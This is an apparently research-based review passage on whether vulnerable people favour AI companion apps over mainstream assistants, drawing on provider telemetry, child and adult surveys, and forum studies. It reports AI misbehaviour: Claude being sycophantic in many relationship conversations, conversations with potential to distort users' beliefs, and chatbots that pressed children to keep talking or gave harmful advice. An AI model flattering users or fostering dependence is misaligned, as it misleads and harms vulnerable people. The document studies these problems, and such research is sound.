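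The wording of a question matters as well. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, the Stanford team tested each draft question on ten public conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports that the model's answers initially matched human labels only 56% of the time. Questions about emotions may be even harder to get right. Anthropic warned the pilot's researchers that its original accuracy tests covered only conversation topics, not judgements of users' emotional states.

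Classifier errors can also distort a trend. If the true rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the reported rate from the classifier that wrongly flags 1% of other users would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. The reported rate could also rise because a provider changed its definitions. If the change raised wrong flags from 0.01% to 0.05% of other users, and the classifier detected 90% of real cases, the reported rate would rise from 0.10% to 0.14% even if the true rate stayed at 0.1%.

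### From one provider's rate to all AI users

Even a perfectly measured rate describes only one product and its users. To illustrate the scale of the problem, Sharma and colleagues apply their rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and estimate that about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. But they expect rates to vary substantially between providers, because models behave differently and attract different people.

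ChatGPT's overall rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential would probably be higher than Claude's even if it gave exactly the same replies, because a smaller share of its use is for software. Software development accounts for about 40% of the Claude conversations in the study, whereas computer programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to United Nations University's summary. The units and dates differ, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. On Claude, such potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software.

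ChatGPT's voice modes provide direct evidence of user sorting within a single provider. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their emotional classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But when they randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional conversations. They concluded that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice. Estimating emotional use across ChatGPT from voice data alone would therefore greatly overstate it. If the choice between voice and text can sort people this strongly, the choice of a separate companion app could plausibly do the same.

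The effect of such sorting on the overall rate depends on how many people use the other products. Suppose that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, and that all other AI products together have 5% as many users, none of whom also use ChatGPT. The combined rate would be twice as high, at 0.30%, if about 3.3% of the other products' users showed such signs, which is 22 times ChatGPT's rate. If the other products had 20% as many users, 1.05% would be enough. ChatGPT's rate could therefore be close to the average across all AI users but far from the rate on a small companion app.

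### What telemetry does well

The size of a large provider's data is a major advantage in measuring rare problems. If one person in a thousand has a particular problem, a survey of 2,000 people will find about two of them. If it finds exactly two, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.36%. Sharma and colleagues' 95% interval for users who had adopted false beliefs runs from 0.045% to 0.052%. This reflects only sampling error, and classification errors could easily be larger, but a survey would have to be enormous to be as precise.

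Telemetry also records behaviour that people might not report. Most users who apparently acted on false beliefs still held them, so they could hardly have reported in a survey that Claude had misled them. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so a provider that relied on satisfaction ratings might count these among its best conversations.

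Telemetry arrives continuously, so it can show changes early. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic does not keep ordinary ones long enough to study a whole year. Disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rate rose even within the highest-risk topics, so a shift in topics could not fully explain the increase. The researchers could not tell whether the new models were responsible, whether people had become more willing to confide in Claude, or whether more vulnerable people had begun to submit ratings.

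A provider can also use what it finds to change its models. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. It identified the kinds of user pressure that made Claude give in and built training scenarios from them. It then tested newer models on the openings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because much else also changed between the two models. Outsiders could not have run this test because they did not have the conversations.

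## Surveys of who uses which AI product

Researchers can survey the same people about all the AI products they use, whereas a provider's telemetry covers only its own products. To detect sorting, they must also record whether each person is in a higher-risk group. Surveys of children in Britain and Australia did both. In each country, vulnerable children were more likely than other children to have used a companion app, but far more vulnerable children had used a mainstream assistant than a companion app.

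### Vulnerable children and companion apps

Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports a British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, carried out in April and May 2025. It counted 188 of them as vulnerable because they had an Education, Health and Care Plan (an official plan for a child with special needs), received special educational needs support, or had a physical or mental health condition that required professional help. This broad definition could include a child with dyslexia or diabetes who has no mental health problem.

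The survey listed well-known chatbots and asked how familiar children were with each. The table shows the share who answered "I've used this before".

| Chatbot | Vulnerable children | Other children | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% | 41% | 1.2 |
| Snapchat's My AI | 41% | 28% | 1.5 |
| Google Gemini | 36% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23% | 19% | 1.2 |
| Character.AI | 17% | 6% | 2.8 |
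| DeepSeek | 15% | 6% | 2.5 |
| Perplexity | 10% | 4% | 2.5 |
| Grok | 9% | 4% | 2.3 |
| Replika | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |

Overall, 71% of vulnerable children had used a chatbot, compared with 62% of the others. Internet Matters also reports that vulnerable children were nearly three times as likely to use companion-style chatbots (17% compared with 6%), the same percentages as for Character.AI. The ratio for Replika is larger but very uncertain, because it is based on about 11 vulnerable children and about 8 others.

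Vulnerable children were more likely to have used each chatbot on the list. The ratios for DeepSeek and Perplexity, which are not companion apps, are almost as high as the one for Character.AI. Vulnerable children may therefore try more chatbots of all kinds, especially less popular ones, or may tick more boxes in surveys. There is some evidence that companionship matters too. Among children who used chatbots, 16% of the vulnerable ones said they did so because they wanted a friend, compared with 6% of all users. But the report doesn't break these answers down by chatbot.

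eSafety's Australian survey gives clearer evidence that sorting is specific to companion apps. Children reported which apps they had ever used, and researchers classified each app by how its maker marketed it. Parents reported any disability or diagnosis that had lasted, or was likely to last, at least six months.

| Group | Children surveyed | Had used an assistant | Had used a companion |
|---|---|---|---|
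| Diagnosed mental health condition | 150 | 81% | 17% |
| Neurodivergent | 367 | 74% | 12% |
| No disability or diagnosis | 1,447 | 79% | 7% |
| Sexually diverse teenagers | 96 | 89% | 27% |
| Straight teenagers | 918 | 88% | 8% |

Children with a mental health condition were about as likely as children with no disability to have used an assistant, but more than twice as likely to have used a companion (17%). A general habit of trying more chatbots does not explain this difference, because it would have raised both figures. Age does not fully explain it either, because only 10% of all teenagers had used a companion, and the figure of 17% would be higher than that even if every child with a mental health condition were a teenager.

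However, the groups are small. If the 150 children with a mental health condition had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% would run from about 12% to 24%. About half of these children were also neurodivergent, so the two groups overlap. "Sexually diverse" includes teenagers who were still working out their sexuality. These teenagers are not necessarily at higher risk of harm, but eSafety suggests that some may use companions because they know few people like themselves offline.

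### Relative and absolute numbers

A group can be much more likely than others to use companion apps even though most of its members do not use them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 80 of 1,000 children use companions, that 250 of the 1,000 are vulnerable, and that vulnerable children are three times as likely as the others to use companions. If x is the share of the other children who use companions:

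(250 × 3x) + (750 × x) = 80

This gives x = 5.3%, so 16% of vulnerable children use companions. The companion users are 40 vulnerable children and 40 others. If 80% of both vulnerable and other children use assistants, 200 vulnerable children use them.

The operator of a companion app would see that half of its users were vulnerable, compared with a quarter of assistant users, but five times as many vulnerable children would be using assistants. Stronger sorting could not reverse this, because even if all 80 companion users were vulnerable, they would make up only 32% of the vulnerable children.

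The survey data show the same pattern. The percentages from Internet Matters imply that about 32 of the 81 children who had used Character.AI were vulnerable (40%), compared with about 90 of the 423 who had used ChatGPT (21%). Vulnerable children therefore made up nearly twice as large a share of Character.AI's users as of ChatGPT's, but almost three times as many had used ChatGPT. The percentage-point gap in use between vulnerable and other children was largest for My AI, an assistant that Snapchat pins to the top of many users' chats. In Australia, about 26 of the 150 children with a mental health condition had used a companion, and about 122 had used an assistant.

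These figures count children who have ever used a product, so they probably exaggerate the importance of companions. In the four weeks before the Australian survey, 65% of children had used an assistant and 4% had used a companion. About half of those who had ever tried a companion had used one in that period, compared with about five-sixths for assistants. But a child who uses a companion for hours a day could matter more than many who tried an assistant once. eSafety asked how often children used chatbots in general, not how often they used each kind. Even exact figures for use would not show where most harm occurs, because harm rates can differ between products.

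### Personal conversations with assistants

Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant had done so for personal or social reasons, which are more relevant than homework to the risk of harm to vulnerable children. The next table shows the share of each product's users who had used it for particular purposes. It also gives an estimate of how common each purpose was among all children, calculated by multiplying that share by the proportion of children who had used that kind of product. The row on flirting covers only teenagers.

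| Purpose | Assistant users | Companion users | All children, with an assistant | All children, with a companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about mental health or well-being | 19% | 15% | 15% | 1% |
| Talking about feelings or challenges | 20% | 23% | 16% | 2% |
| Hanging out or chatting about interests | 15% | 25% | 12% | 2% |
| Role-play | 10% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Flirting or romance (teenagers) | 5% | 21% | 4% | 2% |

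Companion users were about four times as likely as assistant users to flirt with the product, but more teenagers in total had flirted with an assistant. The companion figures are rough because they come from only 77 children, 47 of them teenagers. eSafety also suspects that some children did not want to admit why they used companions. Even so, modest errors would not reverse the estimated gap for mental health advice, which is more than tenfold.

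Children with a diagnosed mental health condition also discussed personal problems with assistants. Of the 126 who had used an assistant or a companion, 39% (about 49 children) had asked for advice about their mental health, compared with 18% of users with no disability. Only about 26 children with a condition had ever used a companion, so at least about 23 of the 49 had asked an assistant. The true number is probably higher, because most companion users did not ask their companion for this kind of advice.

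Among children who had talked to ChatGPT about quite personal things, 9% did so from the first use, 34% after using it a few times and 35% after many times. This fits the argument by Shi and colleagues that emotional support often arises by accident.

Some children also use assistants meant for adults. In Australia, 3% had used Claude, whose terms require users to be at least 18. Of these 53 children, 39% had used it for personal reasons. Some of the conversations in Anthropic's studies of emotional use may therefore have come from children.

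American data also suggest that lonely children are more likely to confide in AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among children who used AI, 45% of those who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. When asked whom they would talk to first about such problems, 14% of children who often felt lonely chose a chatbot, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely.

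The survey did not ask separately about companion apps. Children named the AI tool they used most often, and 40% named ChatGPT. No companion app appears in the published list, which includes tools named by as few as 1%. This suggests few children use a companion as their main AI tool. But Common Sense Media gave the children a definition of AI that did not mention companions, so some users may not have thought to name them.

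Groups of vulnerable children that use companions more do not always report more bad experiences. In the Australian survey, 20% of children who had used either kind of product reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction, such as a chatbot that tried to keep them talking or gave harmful advice. Children with disabilities were about as likely as others to report one, but they were only 5 percentage points more likely to have used a companion, so an effect of companions would have been hard to detect. Sexually diverse teenagers were about twice as likely as straight teenagers to report one (31% compared with 16%). The question covered both kinds of product together, so it is unclear whether companions were responsible.

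### Surveys of adults

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* and found that 93% had used an AI chatbot and 20% had used a companion. They defined a companion as a chatbot "specifically designed to provide emotional support, friendship and conversation" on a platform such as Character.AI or Replika. This definition is close to eSafety's, although the adults surveyed had to decide for themselves whether a product qualified.

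Of the adults who had tried a companion, 31% had done so only once or twice, while 44% used one at least weekly. Weekly companion users therefore made up about 9% of the sample, while 68% used chatbots at least weekly. Of the weekly chatbot users, 31% at least occasionally sought personal and emotional support, which is about 21% of the sample. Some of that support may have come from companions, because the survey's definition of a chatbot included them.

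Among weekly chatbot users in the survey, men had 32% lower odds than other respondents of seeking personal support from chatbots, but 51% higher odds of using them for role-play. Younger people were more likely to do both. Monitoring only role-play products could therefore give a misleading picture of who turns to AI for comfort. The survey did not measure mental health or loneliness, so it cannot show whether vulnerable adults favour AI companions.

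These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. Enock and Margetts warn that this group is likely to be unusually active online, and they cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which 58% of people in the UK had used generative AI and 35% used it at least weekly. DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, found in its 2025/2026 survey that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. If Prolific participants are also more likely than average to try companions, the true figure for companions is below 20%.

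The study also does not establish a trend, because the researchers surveyed people only once. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the results, *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), describes growing use, but Enock and Margetts present the results as a baseline for measuring future change.

### Why estimates of companion use differ so much

In Australia, 8% of children had used an AI companion, but *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) found that 72% of American teenagers had. The report, written for Common Sense Media, used a nationally representative survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) called the use of AI companions "mainstream teen behavior".

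The two surveys defined companion use differently. eSafety counted children who had used an app marketed as a companion. Robb and Mann told teenagers that companions were "like digital friends or characters" and could include ChatGPT or Claude when used as a companion. Their examples included talking through feelings and chatting about "anything on your mind". A teenager who had once asked ChatGPT for sympathy after an argument could count as a companion user in the American survey but not in the Australian one.

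Some teenagers may have applied an even broader definition. Robb and Mann told them to exclude tools that only answered questions or helped with homework, but Robb wondered whether some had confused companions with the models that power them (Education Week, 2025). Asked how they used or viewed companions, 46% of all the teenagers chose "as a tool or program". A third used them for social interaction or relationships, including 12% for emotional or mental health support and 9% as a friend or best friend.

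Much of the apparent difference between the two countries comes from what the researchers counted. About 10% of Australian teenagers had used a companion app, but the figure rises to about 49% if it also includes those who had used an assistant for personal or social reasons. The remaining gap between 49% and 72% could reflect differences in country, date, sampling and wording.

Surveys of young adults have the same problem. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025), which has the same title as the Internet Matters report, surveyed 1,160 people in Britain aged 18 to 24 for the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation. 79% answered yes to "Have you ever used an AI companion?", but many were probably thinking of products like ChatGPT. Only 10% said they used companions for friendship and 4% for romantic and intimate conversations, while 66% cited curiosity about the technology and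 50% life advice.

Young people use companions more than older people do, but age is unlikely to explain the whole gap between this 79% and the 20% that Enock and Margetts found in another Prolific sample. If companion use varied with age as steeply as role-play did in the Oxford survey, roughly a third of people in their early twenties would have used a companion.

| Survey | People surveyed | What counted as a companion | Had ever used one |
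|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | Australia, 10 to 17 | An app marketed as a companion | 8% |
| Internet Matters | UK, 9 to 17 | Character.AI alone | 8% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK, adults | A chatbot designed for support and friendship, on a character-based platform | 20% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13 to 17 | A digital friend or character, including an assistant used as one | 72% |
| Muldoon and Mullally | UK, 18 to 24 | An "AI companion" | 79% |

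Other surveys show how loosely people use the word "companion". In a US and UK survey described in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience using chatbots for companionship. Yet fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. YouGov's *Younger consumers show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low* asked potential users which type of AI companion would interest them most. Of these, 52% chose an assistant for daily tasks and 10% chose a friend for casual conversation.

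A broad definition of companion use helps researchers estimate how many people form relationships with AI, whichever product they use. But it cannot show how many use products that a large provider cannot monitor, because it counts some of that provider's own customers as companion users. If researchers used the 72% figure to estimate how many teenagers OpenAI cannot monitor, they would include teenagers whose only companion was ChatGPT.

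### Users and products that surveys miss

Even when a question is well defined, respondents may not answer it honestly. eSafety recruited children through their parents and warns that some children may have hidden their use of companions. Of the parents whose child had used an assistant, 85% knew the child had used at least one, compared with only 43% for companions. A survey that asked only parents would therefore make companions look even rarer relative to assistants.

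If a third of the Australian children who use companion apps denied it in the survey, the true share of users would be 12%, not the reported 8%. If vulnerable children and others were equally likely to deny it, the ratio between the two groups' rates of use would stay the same. But if vulnerable children were more likely to deny it, sorting would be stronger than the survey suggests.

Surveys can also undercount apps they don't list. The Australian results name 11 companion apps, and children could add others. Internet Matters' results cover only two companion-style chatbots, Character.AI and Replika. Muldoon and Mullally tracked 65 companion apps on the Google Play Store alone. A child who uses an obscure app may not bother to write in its name, or may not think of it as AI. Website traffic can show how popular unlisted apps are, but not whether their visitors are vulnerable.

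People who run open-weight models at home are even harder to count, because questions about named apps give them no obvious place to report it. An answer such as "DeepSeek" could mean either DeepSeek's own app or a downloaded model. The name of an app also does not show whether someone has jailbroken it. These surveys therefore cannot show whether vulnerable people are more likely to use altered or locally run models.

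Surveys may also miss the people at greatest risk. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is unlikely to complete an online questionnaire, and parents who pay little attention to what their child does online may not be willing to sign the child up. Both the person in the episode and the child could be heavy users of AI. Weighting a sample to match the population by age and region does not correct for this, because people of the same age and region can differ greatly in their mental health.

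Finally, a survey carried out at one time cannot separate cause from effect, as Common Sense Media acknowledges for AI use and loneliness. Some vulnerabilities, such as a child's long-standing special educational needs, are unlikely to be effects of AI. But children with such needs might also spend more time online or have fewer friends at school, and either could lead them to companion apps. The published comparisons from Britain and Australia do not adjust for time online or friendships.

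## Studies comparing companion users with assistant users

National surveys include too few companion users to describe them in detail. In the Australian survey, only 77 children had used a companion app. To study loneliness and depression among companion users, researchers have therefore recruited them directly, through paid research panels and online communities. Direct recruitment allows larger groups and more thorough questions, but the volunteers may not resemble a product's other users.

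### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

Manoli and colleagues asked 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users the same questions. Participants had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and were recruited on Prolific and in Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups for each chatbot. The table shows some of the average scores. The standardised difference is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

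| Measure | ChatGPT users | Replika users | Standardised difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 3.09 | 4.30 | 0.37 | 0.022 |
| Loneliness | 3.31 | 4.26 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| Anxiety | 4.42 | 5.30 | 0.27 | 0.090 |
| Neuroticism | 3.55 | 3.67 | 0.08 | 0.643 |
| Extraversion | 3.37 | 3.36 | −0.01 | 0.956 |
| Education | 3.65 | 2.97 | −0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Household income | 5.60 | 4.45 | −0.60 | below 0.001 |

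Replika users were more depressed. They also averaged higher on loneliness and anxiety, but those differences were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the groups were equally lonely or anxious, because even without the adjustment for multiple comparisons, a study of this size had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.30.

The average difference in depression is modest. If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen Replika user would be more depressed than a randomly chosen ChatGPT user about 60% of the time. But the relative difference can be larger among the most depressed users. Under the same assumption, about 10% of Replika users would exceed a depression score that only 5% of ChatGPT users exceeded.

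The groups differed more in income and education than in depression, and the Replika users were on average more than seven years older. Some of the gap in depression may therefore reflect which product people can afford or their stage of life. The three-hour minimum also limits the comparison to heavy users, and casual users of either product could be quite different.

Participants also ranked 16 roles that their chatbot might play, with 16 as the highest score. As the products' marketing would suggest, ChatGPT users put "assistant" first (an average of 14.2) and Replika users put "friend" first (13.0). But Replika users ranked "assistant" and "partner" equally (10.0). ChatGPT users ranked "partner" last (2.7), far below Replika users, but the two groups were much closer on "therapist" (10.1 for Replika and 8.1 for ChatGPT). The groups may differ more in whether they want romance than in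 whether they want emotional help.

The interviews showed a similar pattern. Of the 15 Replika users, 14 mainly wanted companionship, and 13 of the 15 ChatGPT users mainly wanted help with tasks. But about half of the Replika users also used it for practical tasks such as writing or learning a language, and about a third of the ChatGPT users had come to treat it as a confidant or counsellor, often after an upheaval. One of them had started by asking about his son's chronic illness. Loneliness had led people to both products. A 23-year-old man began confiding in ChatGPT when a move to a new city left him isolated, and another man, lonely after separating from his wife, tried Replika on a whim.

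### What Character.AI users say they want

A Stanford team looked for differences among 1,131 adults who used a single companion app, Character.AI. Stanford HAI announced the study in August 2026, when it was published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The team recruited participants on Prolific. They had to be native English speakers in the United States who had used the app for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Of 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 were eligible. Half of those who completed the survey had used the app for more than a year, and about 60% were in a romantic relationship.

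Participants could earn another $20 by installing a browser extension and donating their chat histories. In the published analysis, 237 participants (244 according to Stanford HAI) donated 4,664 sessions and about 465,000 messages.

The researchers measured companionship in three ways. When participants had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, just under 12% chose companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity. When they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words, just over half used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". More than 80% of the donated sessions were mainly about emotional or social support.

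The gap could exist even if people reported their motives truthfully. Someone who uses Character.AI mostly for fun, but also thinks of one character as a friend, would choose entertainment as the main reason. The 80% is also a share of sessions. Donors gave about 20 each on average and chose which ones to share. One model summarised each session and another classified the summary, so some fiction may have been counted as real requests for support. Human annotators agreed with 93% of the classifications, but they were reviewing the models' answers, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

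Even so, a survey that asks only for the main reason would miss at least three-quarters of the people who describe their chatbot as some kind of companion. The 12% therefore doesn't show that companionship is rarer on Character.AI than on ChatGPT, where a third of Manoli and colleagues' interviewees confided in the chatbot, because it counts only people who gave companionship as their main reason.

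The donated chats show that some of the app's users were in serious difficulty. Among conversations with highly personal disclosures, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. The 18.0% cannot be compared with OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or planning, because the Stanford figure covers only conversations selected for highly personal disclosures.

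### Social networks and well-being

The Stanford team asked how many relatives and friends participants could talk to about private matters. People with fewer such confidants were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main purpose for using the app (coefficient −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to −0.01). This appears to mean that about 15% of people with a network one standard deviation smaller than average named companionship, compared with 9% of those with a network one standard deviation larger than average. Since everyone in the study used Character.AI, the result cannot show whether isolated people are more likely to choose it over ChatGPT.

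Companionship use was also associated with lower well-being, which the team measured with six questions on topics including life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. The models in the first column below adjust for how intensely people used chatbots, how long they had used the app, and their age, gender and relationship status. Those in the second column include the size of people's social networks but leave out intensity.

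| Measure of companionship use | Difference in well-being | Difference with network size included |
|---|---|---|
| Named as the main purpose | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) | −0.22 (−0.44 to 0.00) |
| Present in their own description | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) | −0.14 (−0.28 to 0.00) |
| Larger share of donated sessions | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) | −0.27 (−0.43 to −0.11) |

The difference of 0.48 is substantial. In the same model, single people scored 0.47 lower than people in relationships. But the 0.48 difference shrinks by more than half when the model includes network size, so much of it may arise because people who seek companionship from chatbots have fewer people to talk to. That model also leaves out intensity, which could account for some of the change. The result from the donated chats doesn't shrink, although it is based on far fewer people.

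When the team defined companionship use by people's stated main purpose (roughly 130 participants), the link was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensely and among those more willing to disclose personal matters. Neither pattern was statistically significant under the broader definition based on people's own descriptions.

Some of the claims in Stanford HAI's announcement go further than these results. It quotes Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", which a one-time survey cannot establish. The announcement also links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being. In the model that tested this, more intense use was associated with *higher* well-being, and slightly more so for people with small networks. The gap in well-being between companionship users and others was not noticeably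 wider among isolated people. Isolated people had lower well-being to begin with, and companionship use did not make up for this or clearly make it worse.

Longer studies can also leave cause and effect unclear. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study in which Replika use coincided with more signs of distress in people's Reddit posts.

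### Seven kinds of companion user

An average can hide large differences between users. For *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 adults, mostly American, who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. They recruited participants through CloudResearch Connect, another paid panel, and used an algorithm to group those with similar personalities, social lives and patterns of use.

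| Group | People | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 93 (23%) | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 74 (18%) | High | Below average |
| Lonely light users | 59 (15%) | Average | High |
| Lonely moderate users | 55 (14%) | Average | High |
| AI-wary light users | 48 (12%) | Average to low | Low |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 44 (11%) | Average frequency, short sessions | High |
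| Disengaged light users | 31 (8%) | Minimal | Average |

The three groups with high loneliness make up 39% of the sample, but "high" means high compared with the other participants. Any sample, including one of 404 ChatGPT users, would contain some people who were lonelier than the rest. The 39% figure is therefore not evidence that companion users are lonelier than other people.

The groups also overlap. A silhouette score measures how well people fit their own group compared with the nearest alternative, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average here was −0.04, so many participants would have fitted another group about as well. The seven profiles are better read as describing the range of participants than as distinct types of person.

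Time spent with a chatbot was only weakly related to loneliness. The fulfilled dependent users had some of the longest sessions and showed as many signs of problematic use as the lonely moderate users, but were less lonely than average. Across the whole sample, session length explained only about 1% of the variation in loneliness, and it was no longer a significant predictor after Liu and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. Neuroticism and a small social network were much better predictors. An operator that used hours of use to identify vulnerable users would therefore flag many contented people and miss many lonely ones.

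Companionship made up only 12% of participants' initial reasons, behind curiosity about the technology (31%) and entertainment (26%). These seem to be percentages of all answers, so the percentage of participants who gave companionship as a reason would be somewhat higher. The mix of products may also matter, since the most widely used was Snapchat's assistant, My AI (31.6%), just ahead of Character.AI (30.4%) and Replika (22.6%).

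### AI partners on ChatGPT

In one large online community, most people in love with an AI seem to use ChatGPT rather than a companion app, which suggests that users don't sort neatly between the two kinds of product. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members who discuss their relationships with AI. The researchers collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used a Claude model to classify each one.

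| Product in the post | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or another OpenAI product | 36.7% |
| Claude | 3.5% |
| Character.AI | 2.6% |
| Replika | 1.6% |
| Local or open-source models | 1.3% |

OpenAI's products appeared in almost nine times as many posts as Character.AI and Replika combined. These shares of posts do not show what share of members have a partner that runs on ChatGPT, because someone who posts every week is counted many times and roughly half of the posts identified no product.

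Of the members' posts that explained how a relationship began, 61% described an unplanned start, most often while the person was using AI for work or another task. Members have some reason to prefer this account, since it counters the stereotype of the desperate loner, and many introduce themselves by insisting that they were not looking for love. But it also fits the evidence that emotional support from assistants often starts unintentionally.

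Some of the posts came from people at obvious risk. The model classified 9.5% of posts as showing emotional dependence or addiction, 4.6% as showing confusion about reality and 1.7%, or about 26 posts, as showing suicidal thoughts. It classified 25.4% as describing a clear overall benefit and 3.0% as describing clear overall harm. These rates are rough, because when Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeated the classification with a second model, the results agreed only moderately. People whose relationships ended badly may also have left a forum that exists to support such relationships.

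The forum is good evidence that people also form intense attachments outside companion apps, and that OpenAI holds the records of many of them. It is much weaker evidence of what share of them involves each product. Replika and Character.AI users have their own busy forums, so they have less need of a general one. The collection period also included August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the model behind many members' partners, and about a sixth of the discussion concerned model changes and loss. Finally, top-ranked posts reflect what members found most engaging, which in that month was probably ChatGPT.

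A different choice of forums reverses the result. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, drew 9,172 quotations from r/CharacterAI and 2,635 from r/ChatGPT. Age may explain part of the difference, because r/MyBoyfriendIsAI admits only adults. But neither set of counts is adjusted for forum size or the number of people who use each product.

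That last adjustment could change what the ChatGPT figure means. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, while Character.AI had reported about 20 million users in March 2024, a ratio of 40 to one. In the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts, ChatGPT outnumbered Character.AI by only 14 to one. On these very rough numbers, a Character.AI user was almost three times as likely as a ChatGPT user to appear in the forum. Most AI partners could therefore run on ChatGPT even if companion app users are far more likely to want one.

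### The missing comparison

To measure sorting, researchers need to know what share of each product's users are vulnerable. The Reddit study starts with people who have an AI partner and counts the products they use, so it has no data on those products' other users. The Stanford and MIT surveys measure loneliness and isolation carefully but have no comparison group of assistant users. Only Manoli and colleagues applied the same measures to companion users and assistant users, but they recruited partly from fan communities, where users who had lost interest in Replika would be hard to find. Their result suggests modest sorting by depression among heavy users but gives little indication of how large the difference would be among all users.

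A better study would take several products and survey a random sample of people who had used each one in the past month, with the same questions about depression, loneliness, diagnoses and suicidal thoughts for everyone. It would also record every product each person used and for how long, since someone who uses both Replika and ChatGPT belongs in both samples. The Australian survey came closest to this for children, but it included too few companion users to give a precise answer.

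A study of common problems would need a manageable number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if a problem affected 5% of one product's users and 10% of another's, researchers would need about 435 users of each. If 4% of adults had used a companion app in the past month, the same share as among the Australian children, researchers would have to screen about 11,000 people to find 435 companion users. Rare problems are much harder to study. If 0.15% of assistant users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week and the rate among companion users were three times as high, researchers would need about 5,200 users of each product and would have to screen about 130,000 people to find enough companion users.

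## Traffic to companion sites and use of open-weight models

Researchers struggle to find enough companion users through surveys, whereas web traffic data and usage logs cover millions of people. These records count visits, tokens or downloads and don't measure mental health, but they can help show how much AI use takes place outside the large providers' own chatbots.

### A scan of 110 companion platforms

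Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, estimated traffic to 110 AI platforms between January and March 2025. They searched the web for terms such as "AI companion", "AI friend" and "AI girl/boyfriend", and kept the platforms for which SimilarWeb, a web analytics company, had data. Seven were general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers classed the rest by intended use: 49 for romance or sex, 19 for care such as emotional support, 19 for tasks such as scheduling, and 20, including Character.AI, for a mixture. (These add up to 107, although the paper gives the total as 103.)

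The headline totals are 46 to 91 million visits a month in the UK and 1.1 to 2.2 billion worldwide. Most of these visits were to the seven assistants. Qian and colleagues assumed that a certain share of assistant use is companionship, and counted that share of the assistants' visits. The dedicated platforms alone received about 12 million visits a month in the UK and 0.3 billion worldwide. The paper compares its UK total with Instagram's 67.3 million monthly visits, but the dedicated platforms had less than a fifth as many visits as Instagram.

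The totals therefore depend heavily on the assumed share. The lowest share, 3.4%, is based on Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude. Qian and colleagues calculated it by adding the 2.9% of conversations that were affective to the 0.5% that involved companionship or role-play, although the 2.9% already appears to include the 0.5%. The highest, 39.8%, comes from about 327 people in the OpenAI and MIT trial who had no set topic, and it includes small talk. They had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, so some may have chatted just to fill the time. Emotional support alone accounted for 17.3% in the same trial.

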